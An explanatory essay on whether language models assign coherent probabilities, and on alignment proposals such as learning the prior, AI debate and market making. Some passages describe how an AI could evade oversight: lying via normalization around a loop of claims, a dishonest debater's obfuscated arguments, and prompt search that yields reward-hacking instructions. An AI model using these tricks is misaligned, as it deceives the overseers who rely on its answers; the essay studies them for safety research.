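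Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, including these six. The last column shows what happens if a forecaster answers 0.5 to everything.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Does 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | yes |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the Boole-Fréchet bounds | yes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | yes |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | yes |
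| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | no |
| Chain of three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | no |

To compare failures of different checks, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecaster. They imagine a market whose starting prices are the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves a claim's price from *p* to *q* receives log(*q*/*p*) dollars if the claim is true and log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) dollars if it is false. A negative amount is a loss.

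Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. The trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1, and gains one cent whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the sure profit is at least about one cent. An error of the same size counts for more when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give the trader nearly six cents.

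The tests covered eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some prompted in more than one way. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles and concerned events after the models' training data ended. The combinations of model and prompting method that gave more coherent answers also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. One plausible reason is that cautious, uninformative answers pass many of the checks. Answering 0.5 to everything passes seven of the ten, but fails both checks that multiply conditional probabilities.

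Better models may be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model coherent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by building a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until no one could make a sure profit by betting against them. It did better on the checks they had designed it to pass, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. This is consistent with the theorem that some coherent set of forecasts always beats an incoherent one. The theorem guarantees a better total score for the whole set, not a better answer to any particular question, and the total gain can be tiny.

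### Seven models and a hidden cause

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven much newer models on the law of total probability, using a latent variable that the models had to infer. In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful and usually right, or careless and right only slightly more than half the time. The prompt gives each source's track record, but not whether the source is careful or careless.

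In separate conversations, Potash asks for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, the Gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

where 0.258 is the probability that the Gazette is careful and 0.307 is the probability of closure. A coherent model's direct answer to the first question must equal the sum it gets from its other answers, even if all of them are wrong.

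Potash measures the gap between the two in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average gaps below come from 90 problems with a latent variable, and the figures for persistent gaps and wording noise come from a subset that Potash asked in three wordings.

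| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent gap | Wording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
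| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The best two models are very coherent on these problems. For the others, the gap may come from noise or from judgments that really conflict. If changing "What is the probability that" to "How likely is it that" moves the gap from positive to negative, the model's answers are unstable, and averaging several of them will help. If the gap stays the same in every wording, the model's judgments conflict. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's is mostly noise, while more of Gemini's persists across wordings.

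GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku each have a statistically clear persistent gap, though GPT's is small. The estimates are rough, and even Opus's, estimated at 0.00, could be as high as 0.14. The persistent gaps are positive on some problems and negative on others, so subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't remove them.

Standard checks would have missed most of this incoherence. Every model's probabilities for the possible states of the latent variable typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. GPT-5's forecasts of the 2020 US election also passed this kind of check but broke the conjunction rule.

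### Conjunctions are harder

The largest gaps were on claims made of several smaller claims. Potash built these from a collection of statements that take several facts to verify, replacing real names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. One claim is that the publisher Ostrander & Pell has its headquarters in the Halvard Building, that it publishes Corwin Ashby, and that Ashby's books cover subjects including the Cold War and mathematics. The models receive reports on these claims from sources of varying reliability and estimate the probability that all three are true.

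The latent variable can be whether Ostrander & Pell publishes Ashby. If it doesn't, the whole statement is false. The probability that it does is 0.487, and in that case the whole statement has a probability of 0.939, so the correct answer is 0.487 × 0.939, or about 0.46.

| Average gap (log-odds) | Finding a fault, evidence in words | Conjunction, evidence in numbers | Conjunction, evidence in words |
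|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

In the first column, the models use phrases like "usually" and "rare as a cause" to judge which of three faults a machine has. They do this well, so vague words aren't the main difficulty. Combining vague evidence about several linked claims is much harder, and a long description in ordinary prose requires it.

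Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole statement a higher probability than their other answers implied, as people often do with conjunctions (the conjunction fallacy), but Gemini tended to give it a lower one.

### Does incoherence reveal mistakes?

Potash knew the correct answer to every problem and found that incoherent answers were also less accurate for every model. The correlation between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was 0.1 or less, though GPT and Opus had only a few gaps that large.

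Potash points out that part of this link is automatic. If two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.5 in log-odds, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. The gap is still a useful warning sign when nobody knows the correct answer.

When a model's direct answer conflicts with the sum of its answers for the parts, we can't tell from the conflict which estimate to trust. When the two conflicted badly, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku. Over all the problems, each model's sum beat its direct answer in fewer than half of cases, so splitting a question into parts is no more reliable a remedy for these models than for people.

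Stability can also be a clue to accuracy. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (*Is This Your Final Answer?*, 2026) put a harmless sentence on the same topic before each question, such as a remark about tourists before a sum about visitors to a palace. They scored each answer by how little the added sentence changed the model's responses. On arithmetic problems, a correct answer scored better than an incorrect one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On high-school statistics, it did so only 60% of the time, so a stable answer can easily be wrong.

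Longer reasoning didn't make Potash's models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, although they differ from the others in many other ways. A fairer comparison is between the same model's answers to the same problem in three wordings. The wording that led to the most reasoning did not, on average, produce more coherent answers than the other two.

Letting a model reason at all can still make a large difference. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models invented proteins to identify, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. In one case, the correct posterior for the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and exactly 0.967 with reasoning. Potash's models were also close to perfect on calculations like this one, where every number was supplied.

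### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues also tested how much coherence depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. They asked thirty sets of forecasting questions, first in separate conversations and then in a single one. The sets tested whether two wordings of the same event got the same probability, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, and whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one.

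In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win? | 55% |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date? | 60% | Will it control at least 75%? | 80% |
| Will a conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will its death toll reach four figures before 2027? | 10% |

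The three models tested broke most of the rules more than half the time when the questions came in separate conversations. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed on one set of the thirty. The older Qwen 2.5 32B also improved. The test counts any violation, however small, so the high failure rates partly reflect minor fluctuations, but a jump from 60% to 80% for a narrower event is a large violation.

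Filbry and colleagues interpret this as showing that the models can apply the rules but don't keep a lasting set of probabilities from one conversation to the next. That fits the results, and it makes the models different from the students in the Linda experiment, who gave the same average ranks whether or not they saw both statements. But a model with access to its earlier answers can become coherent just by adjusting each new answer to fit them. If it starts with 50% for a Democrat in one conversation and 45% in another, its answers can be coherent within each conversation but inconsistent between the two.

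Keeping six related questions in one conversation is practical. The same approach may not work for the thousands of joint and conditional probabilities that a long description involves, because connections between distant claims are much harder to notice than the connection between an event and its opposite.

### From pairs of claims to hundreds

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for coherence in language models' internal activity instead of in their answers. They trained probes, small classifiers that use this activity to estimate whether a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They tested twelve open models from 2024 and 2025 on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

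For each pair of statements, the probes estimated a probability for each statement and for one given the other. At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent in any model and subject, but most were fairly close. Making a pair coherent typically required changing each probability by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. These figures depend on the probes as well as the models. In a second version of the test, the probes also gave different results for "x and P" and "P and x", although the order of two claims can't affect the probability that both are true.

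Dies and colleagues note that even a perfect result on every pair wouldn't show that one distribution could produce all the probabilities together. In the exam timetable example, the parent's probabilities were coherent for any three exams but not for all four. The study involved up to a million pairs for a single model and subject, and checking whether one distribution fits them all is far harder than checking each pair.

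Even if a model's probabilities for a hundred claims all come from one distribution, their joint probability could still be badly wrong. A model that gave each claim a reasonable marginal probability and treated the claims as independent would be coherent. The forecaster who never thought of the storm was also coherent, but was wrong by a factor of over a million.

Small errors can also add up over a long chain of claims. Suppose each of a hundred claims should have a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it. If a model overestimates every factor by 0.08 in log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap, the joint probability is about 2.2 times too high. With Haiku's average gap of 0.37, it is about 23 times too high. If errors of the same size are equally likely to go either way, many of them cancel. The joint probability is then typically off by less than 10% with GPT-6.1 Sol's gap, and too low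 by a factor of about two with Haiku's. Potash found that gaps vary in direction from problem to problem, which is encouraging, but his longest conjunctions had only five parts, and claims about the same world may share errors that unrelated problems don't.

Failing a small coherence test is more conclusive than passing one. If a model's probabilities for two claims and their conjunction are incoherent, no distribution over a hundred claims can match them, because any such distribution would give those three coherent probabilities. The persistent gaps in Potash's results are therefore an obstacle to treating a model's answers as samples from a hidden table.

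Longer bundles can be tested too. One could ask a model for the chain-rule probabilities of twenty linked claims in one order, then again in another order. This takes only forty questions, and the two products must be equal if the model is coherent. A large difference would show that the model's joint probability depends on the order of the claims. Even if the products were equal, the model could still be wrong about how the claims are connected.

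## Can people supply the prior that "learning the prior" requires?

Language models can't yet reliably assign probabilities to long descriptions, but "learning the prior", an AI safety proposal Paul Christiano made in 2020, asks people to do it instead. It aims to build an AI system that draws the conclusions a person would draw from a set of data, even when there is far too much data for anyone to read. This requires people to judge how probable a long text is before taking the data into account.

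### Huskies on snow

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Suppose we have a set of photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky is on snow, and we want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network could do very well on the first set by learning that a lot of white in the bottom half of the picture means "husky". The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fits those photographs equally well, but nothing in the training makes the network learn this rule instead. A person would immediately prefer the rule about the dog's appearance, even without knowing what a husky looks like.

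Barnes is mainly concerned with AI systems that have better information than the people supervising them. We can train such a system only on questions whose answers we can check, and hope that it will also answer other questions truthfully. It might instead learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it has information that person lacks. These two policies produce the same answers in training, just as the two husky rules do.

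Learning the prior tries to have people, rather than the network, generalise from snow to grass. It uses a background text called z, which here is a set of instructions for recognising breeds.

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and a model learns to predict their judgments. This gives an estimate of log P(z).
2. People look at single photographs and judge how likely each label is, assuming that z is true. A second model learns to predict these judgments.
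3. A computer searches for the z that maximises

   log P(z) + the sum of log P(label | photograph, z) over the first set.

As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of that text too, and both models train on the new judgments.
4. People label a sample of the second set using the winning z. A third model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

If the labels are independent given z, the total in step 3 is the logarithm of z's posterior probability plus a constant that doesn't depend on z. The text with the highest total is therefore the one a person would find most probable after studying the whole first set, even though nobody has to look at more than one photograph at a time.

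Both husky rules get the same sum from the data, so P(z) alone decides between them. If people find the rule about wolves a thousand times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, its score is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A difference of one nat means being about 2.7 times as probable.

### What stops z from listing the answers?

The prior also removes the advantage of listing individual labels in z. Suppose there are a hundred breeds and our labellers can't tell any of them apart. The search could add the claim "photograph 17 shows a husky" to z. Anyone using z would then raise the probability of the correct label from 1/100 to almost 1, which increases the log-likelihood by 4.6 nats. But before seeing the labels, a person should have given that claim a probability of only 1/100, so adding it also lowers the log prior by 4.6 nats, and the total score doesn't improve. A good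 general rule lowers the log prior only once but improves the prediction for every photograph of the breed, so it can score higher than a list.

This only works if people penalize z according to its full joint probability. If the labels are independent, a list of a thousand has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ and should get a penalty of about 4,600 nats. But someone who judged long conjunctions by imagining a few examples, as in the Bayesian sampler, might give the list a probability of 0.05, which is a penalty of only 3 nats. The search would then pick the list, which fits the first set perfectly but contains nothing about the second.

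Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask people for log P(z) directly, and suggests asking them which of two texts is more plausible. In principle, comparisons can supply what the search needs, which is the difference in log P(z) between texts. The size of that difference matters because the search trades plausibility against fit. Models trained on comparisons usually estimate it from how consistently people choose the same text. If everyone prefers the general rule to the list, their choices look the same whether the rule is a thousand times as probable or 10²⁰⁰⁰ times.

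### From a page to a library

Barnes intends this scheme for subjects where, unlike with dog breeds, no guide exists and the patterns are too complicated for a person to pick up from a few examples. For the scheme to compete with a network trained directly on the data, z has to be able to contain whatever that network could learn. For vision, z would be an extremely long text, and Barnes finds it much less clear how to write instructions that would let a person predict how proteins fold.

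One option is to let z be as long as a library and have AI assistants find the relevant passages. Another is to make z a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person who trusts the notes can run the network on a photograph and see what it detects. But a note that labels the snow detector a husky detector fits the first set just as well as a correct one, so the prior has to give it a low probability. A person might do this after noticing that the "husky" neuron depends only on snow, not on ears, tail or coat. P(z) therefore has to cover every note together with the wiring it describes.

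Using a large z is easier than judging how probable it is. A person labelling one photograph may need only the few pages about similar dogs, but P(z) depends on every page and on how the pages bear on one another. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

### Two candidates

Even when people judge the probability of each claim correctly, misjudging how the claims depend on each other can change which text wins. Suppose the search has narrowed to two candidate texts. The first contains 1,000 near-duplicate claims, which are practically all true or all false together. The second contains 100 independent claims. Every claim in both has a probability of 0.99, and the first text fits the data better by 5 nats.

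| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data, relative to the second | 5.00 | 0 |
| log P(z), treating all claims as independent | −10.05 | −1.01 |
| **Total** | **−5.05** | **−1.01** |
| log P(z), with the true dependence | −0.01 | −1.01 |
| **Total** | **4.99** | **−1.01** |

The marginal probabilities alone don't determine which text is more probable. The first text is about 400 times as probable as the second, but someone who treats all the claims as independent will choose the second and consider it about 57 times as probable as the first.

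People can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the thousand claims were independent and people took them for restatements of one fact, the text's penalty would be 0.01 nats instead of 10.05. A search over millions of texts will tend to find the texts whose prior probability people overestimate most, because those get the highest scores.

More data would help with this pair. If the first text keeps its advantage on new photographs, having a hundred times as many photographs would give it a lead of 500 nats, and an error of 10 nats in the prior would no longer matter. But more photographs of huskies on snow would not help separate the rule about wolves from the rule about white pixels. The prior matters most when two texts give the same predictions for the data we have but different predictions for data we don't have, which is the situation the proposal was designed for.

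### From huskies to tomatoes

With exact duplicates, people could delete the extra copies. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described a harder version of the problem in notes from January 2021, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger later published with comments as *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). Irving gives a series of sentences that starts with the one about huskies being large, fluffy and like wolves. Over the next three sentences, he changes "looks quite like" to "very similar to", then "large" to "big", and then describes huskies as "closely related" to wolves. After many more small changes, the series ends up at "Tomatoes are usually red."

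Suppose each sentence has a probability of 0.9. Any selection from the first four also has a joint probability of about 0.9, because they are almost the same claim. Adding the sentence about tomatoes lowers it to about 0.8, because tomatoes have almost nothing to do with huskies. Sentences between these two extremes are harder to handle. Neural networks represent sentences as points in a continuous space, so a path of small steps connects any two, however unrelated they are.

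Suppose a series has fifty sentences, each with a probability of 0.9. If one sentence is true, the next is true with probability 0.99, and each sentence depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The probability that the first and second are both true is then 0.89. It falls to 0.84 for the first and eleventh, and to 0.81 for the first and last, which is about what it would be if they were independent. The probability that all fifty are true is 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.55.

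A person might try to sort the sentences into groups, treat each group as a single claim, and multiply:

| How the person sorts the fifty sentences | Estimated joint probability |
|---|---|
| One group | 0.90 |
| Two groups | 0.81 |
| Five groups | 0.59 |
| Fifty separate claims | 0.005 |

Five or six groups would come close, but we can't determine that number from the sentences, because every boundary between groups separates two sentences that mean nearly the same thing.

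The example also rules out assuming that each claim depends on at most some fixed number of others. In a smooth space of sentences, we can always write more paraphrases of a claim, so it can have as many dependent neighbours as we like. Theorems such as the Lovász local lemma, which shows when a set of unlikely failures can all be avoided at once, and Barvinok's result on computing joint probabilities from small groups rely on limits of this kind.

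A weaker assumption can still hold. In the series of fifty, once we know whether a sentence's two immediate neighbours are true, the other sentences don't affect its probability. We can therefore calculate the joint probability from the probabilities of single claims and neighbouring pairs alone: 0.891⁴⁹ / 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.55. This calculation requires knowing that the sentences form a chain, which someone reading a library wouldn't know.

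### Can people judge small groups and work out the rest?

Irving hoped that something similar might be true of z in general. His n-way assumption is that "p(z) can be computed from all n-way probabilities", for some manageable n. He deliberately left open how to do the computation. He gave the Wiener process, a path that wanders at random, as an example where the assumption holds with n = 2. Knowing where the path is at one moment makes its past and future independent. Irving hoped that, for any two claims, we could choose a few others that would make the two independent in the same way once we knew them.

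He thought people already reason like this when they build an argument from a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. The method is vulnerable when somebody else picks the statements, because a speaker can make the set seem far less probable than it is by choosing claims that look independent but aren't, as in the first of the two texts above.

Taken literally, the assumption is false for any fixed n, as the four-sided die showed for pairs. Irving and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether something close to it might be good enough.

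Shah suggested estimating P(z) by debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The first system might estimate 10⁻³⁰ by multiplying 10⁻¹³ for the first half of z by 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The second system might agree about the first half but give the second half 10⁻¹¹, which makes its estimate 10⁻²⁴. They would then split the disputed half and repeat this until they disagreed about a single sentence, which takes about twenty rounds if z has a million sentences. One system might then argue that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 given the rest of z, because it has a probability of 0.99 on its own and nothing else in z changes that.

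Irving replied that this looked like the n-way assumption with n = 2. The machines do the splitting by themselves, and the person judges only one or two statements at the end. If those judgments are enough to reconstruct P(z), then small groups of statements must determine it.

Shah disagreed, arguing that since a person can't tell immediately whether anything in z affects the last sentence, the systems would debate that too, quoting the relevant parts of z. He saw this as ordinary debate with a large reference work, and asked why, if it was impossible here, debate wouldn't also fail on ordinary questions. Irving answered that a method can work for some questions without working for all. Neither could say what such a debate would look like or whether a person could check it, and Irving took this as some evidence that no such protocol exists, or at least that finding one would take work.

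Arithmetic gives a further reason to side with Irving. The two estimates in Shah's example differ by a factor of a million. If z has a thousand sentences and the disagreement is spread evenly over them, the estimates for each sentence differ by only 1.4%. The debate would end with a person having to decide whether a sentence has a probability of 0.970 or 0.983 given 999 others. (Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, has one of the AI systems estimate the probabilities of subclaims.)

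### Three ways out

Shah also pointed out that the n-way assumption is probably only a good approximation. As AI systems become more capable, they should eventually find misleading arguments that exploit the cases where it fails. He saw three possible responses. We could show that there are no such arguments, or find a way to block them. We could accept them, on the grounds that a slightly wrong prior does no harm in practice. Or we could increase n as the systems improve, so that the misleading arguments stay too hard to find.

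Irving favoured a softened version of the first response, though he wasn't sure that learning the prior works at all. He compared the problem to rounding errors in computers, which store most numbers only approximately. For some methods of calculation, mathematicians have proved that the errors stay within known limits, so no system, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds them. Similarly, a false but nearly true assumption might need only a fixed safety margin, which wouldn't have to grow with the intelligence of the system looking for flaws.

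That is a good answer to the idea that a clever enough opponent can exploit any approximation. But rounding errors have a proven limit, and nobody has proved one for the n-way assumption. Linial and Nisan's worst cases suggest that no useful limit exists for texts in general. To establish a margin, someone would have to show that the texts the search can reach don't behave like those worst cases. Irving accepted that we would first need to understand how the assumption fails.

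The other two responses look weaker. An error about dependence can be large, since in the two-candidate example it changed the odds by a factor of about 23,000. Increasing n means asking people about larger groups of claims, and people don't get better at judging those when AI systems improve.

### Around a closed loop

Another kind of error can escape every local check. Suppose a wall clock has stopped, and twelve claims say that its hour hand is between 12 and 1, between 1 and 2, and so on round the dial. Exactly one claim is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. A person asks an AI system about three neighbouring hours and gets 0.2 for each. Those answers can be coherent, because they leave 0.4 for the other nine claims. But if the system also gives 0.2 to each of the other nine in later conversations, the total is 2.4.

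Irving imagined a much longer loop, made by following a closed path through the space of sentences. A debate can cover only a small part of it, so a system could "lie via normalization" by giving a high probability to whichever part is under discussion. No single debate would expose the inconsistency.

Irving concluded that learning the prior, if it works, must estimate the normalisation constant, which debate alone doesn't do. This constant is the total by which we would have to divide the numbers to make them add up to 1. We could estimate it by sampling. If a few randomly chosen hours on the clock all get 0.2, the estimated total is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, and training can push the numbers down. Irving expected this to work even for loops far too long to go round. But sampling can fail when the probability is spread unevenly. If nearly all of it belongs to one statement in a billion, a sample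 of a thousand will almost certainly miss that statement.

Irving's more practical example comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. The supply of goods is elastic if producers respond to extra demand mainly by making more. Cowen argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it is inelastic. Irving didn't vouch for the economics, but suppose it is right, and an AI system gives a probability of 0.7 to "stimulus makes sense" in one conversation and 0.7 to "a higher minimum wage makes sense" in another. At most one of these claims can be true, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.4. If someone asks about elasticity, though, the system can say that supply is probably elastic in the first conversation and probably inelastic in the second.

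If both policies came up in the same debate, *cross-examination* could catch the conflict. This rule lets one debater question separate copies of the other, which can't coordinate their answers. Hubinger suggested extending it to "cross-examination of the zeroth debater". A debater could then question a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the current debate's topic, and cite what the opponent would have answered on a different topic.

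Hubinger connected this to his proposal, AI safety via market making. In it, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and a second model shows the person information that will change the prediction. The predictions act like market prices, and the second model can cite the prices of other questions. Hubinger thought the whole market could be seen as a kind of z that trading keeps consistent.

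He also noted that both ideas are limited because an inconsistency may involve so many claims that nobody can explain it briefly enough for a person to follow, and then the market can't correct it. Market making therefore assumes that every relevant argument has a short summary, which Hubinger considered very similar to the n-way assumption. This is a strong assumption because, in the exam timetable example with a hundred exams, checking that a Dutch book wins under every possible timetable may be as hard as the original problem.

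One way to ease the limit is to let the transcript contain links to further text, which the person can pass back to the market for help. In theory, this expands what the method could solve from problems solvable in exponential time to every problem a computer can solve at all. Hubinger called the practical implications very unclear.

### When the prior is a network

Nobody in this discussion expected z to remain a long text. Irving wanted a network that produces statements with probabilities on request, and that people can ask to clarify terms such as "husky" or "fluffy". He thought z would probably end up as the weights of the AI system itself, the numbers that training adjusts. The prior would then not be a separate object, and no statement would exist until someone asked for it.

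Attaching probabilities changes the form of the penalty but not the need for dependence. If a person gives a claim 0.5 and z gives it 0.9, a standard measure of the difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

A thousand independent claims of this kind would cost z 368 nats, but a thousand restatements of one claim should still cost 0.37.

If z is a network's billions of weights, people have no opinions about it directly, so their prior can influence it only through whichever statements someone draws out and checks. Irving began his notes expecting the best version of learning the prior to turn into debate with cross-examination. By the end he no longer quite believed this, because of the extra step of estimating the total around the loop. According to Irving, Christiano hoped that the arguments people judge could match the structure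 of the network's reasoning almost exactly. Irving doubted that this was practical and preferred a system that leaves some questions unanswered and reports its uncertainty, provided it can still settle a vast number of others.

### Where the prior is a single phrase

The parts of the scheme do work together when each hypothesis is very short. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, modelled how people guess a hidden rule from examples. In the number game, a person learns that 16 belongs to a hidden set and rates how likely other numbers are to belong to it. Ellis had a language model propose up to a hundred rules in English, such as "powers of two", and weighted each by its prior and by how well it explained the examples.

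If the examples are drawn at random from the set, each one that fits both a narrow rule and a broad rule raises the odds of the narrow rule relative to the broad one. There are 7 powers of two from 1 to 100 and 50 even numbers. After 16 alone, the likelihood ratio is 50/7, or about 7 to 1, in favour of "powers of two". After 16, 8, 2 and 64, it is about 2,600 to 1, so "even numbers" is more probable only if its prior is more than 2,600 times as high.

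Ellis inferred the prior from how people generalise, which avoids the trouble they have with stating how plausible a rule is. He scored each rule with a formula based on 384 numerical features of its wording, and adjusted the formula until the whole model's predictions matched people's ratings. With the fitted prior, the model's predictions came very close to the average ratings of eight people on ratings left out of the fitting.

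A larger test used data from 1,596 people learning 112 concepts about coloured shapes, such as "green triangles". With the fitted prior, the model explained 81% of the variation in their answers, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. A prior taken directly from a language model's text probabilities did much worse, because it depended on a rule's wording rather than its meaning. The fitted prior also generalized to two new concepts. The model predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority color" after two batches of examples, and 16 new participants learned it rapidly.

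This is evidence that we can learn a human prior from behaviour and use it in a search over English text. But a rule like "green triangles" is scored as a single phrase, so nobody had to combine the probabilities of separate claims. Ellis thought it unclear whether the method could scale to complex systems of rules.

Later work on the same lines used an even simpler prior. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), the model plays a version of the game Zendo, building scenes out of blocks to discover a hidden rule. A rule's prior is inversely proportional to its number of words. This mild preference for short rules is sensible, but it would work very badly for a long z. A list of a hundred dog labels at five words each would have a log prior only about 6 nats lower than a one-word rule, and could gain 460 nats in log likelihood.

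The Zendo results also show that the prior that best matches people's answers isn't always the most accurate. People judged 5.26 of 8 test scenes correctly on average. The model scored 6.55 when limited to strict rules, and 5.35 when rules could have exceptions. The version with exceptions explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy across rules and types of scene, compared with 10% for the strict version. The hidden rules were in fact strict, which favoured the strict version. Copying people's prior will also copy mismatches like this one between the rules they expect and the actual rules.

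People seem to reason well about small sets of connected claims. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a system that reads an ordinary-language description of a situation and builds a small probabilistic model of only the relevant variables. In three experiments, the system's predictions matched people's judgments about as closely as those judgments matched one another. This supports Irving's view that people cope by working with a few statements at a time. But it doesn't show that the models a person builds for different questions are consistent with one another, which the elasticities example calls into doubt.

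### Searching for text without a prior

The search for z also closely resembles a method already in use. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) improved a language model's performance by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. A second model read the results of each attempt, proposed better instructions, and kept those that earned more reward. The instructions correspond to z and the reward corresponds to the fit to the data, but nothing corresponds to the prior, P(z).

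The researchers chose tasks whose reward was deliberately flawed. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following the hint. The search produced instructions to exploit the flaw, as expected without a prior. These instructions were usually in plain English, so a reader could find them. When a language model deleted them, the unwanted behaviour decreased and performance on the intended task improved. Such deletion is a crude substitute for a prior, because it rejects individual lines without assigning a probability to the text as a whole.

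In two of the three tasks, no set of readable instructions performed as well as ordinary training of the weights. Biddulph and Carroll note that a single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information. This supports Barnes's worry that some knowledge may be hard to put into words.

In June 2026, a commenter on Biddulph's forum post about the work, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, said it had "big similarities" to imitative generalisation and knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation itself. The post also describes a few cases where deleting the main description of the unwanted behaviour did not fully stop the behaviour, because the remaining lines indirectly caused some of it. The model that edited the instructions had read those lines and left them in.

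## Can debate between AI systems supply the missing probabilities?

Shah's plan for estimating P(z) relied on debate to settle questions no person could judge directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate and a person decide which gave the most true and useful information. In recursive debate, the first system supports its answer with a few subclaims, the second picks the subclaim it thinks is wrong, and the first must then support that one in the same way. After enough rounds, they disagree about something small enough for the person to check.

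This works only if the second debater knows which subclaim is wrong.

### A mistake that nobody can find

In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew had to contain an error, though neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

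They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that fast tests show is not prime, although nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably picking the false one would amount to factoring the number.

A similar trick works for any false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A with probability 1/2 and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the two subclaims is false. The debater can then split each subclaim in the same way, using new statements, and exactly one of the four results is false. Each further round doubles the number of subclaims but leaves only one false.

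| Rounds | Subclaims | Probability of each | All true, if independent | All true, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |
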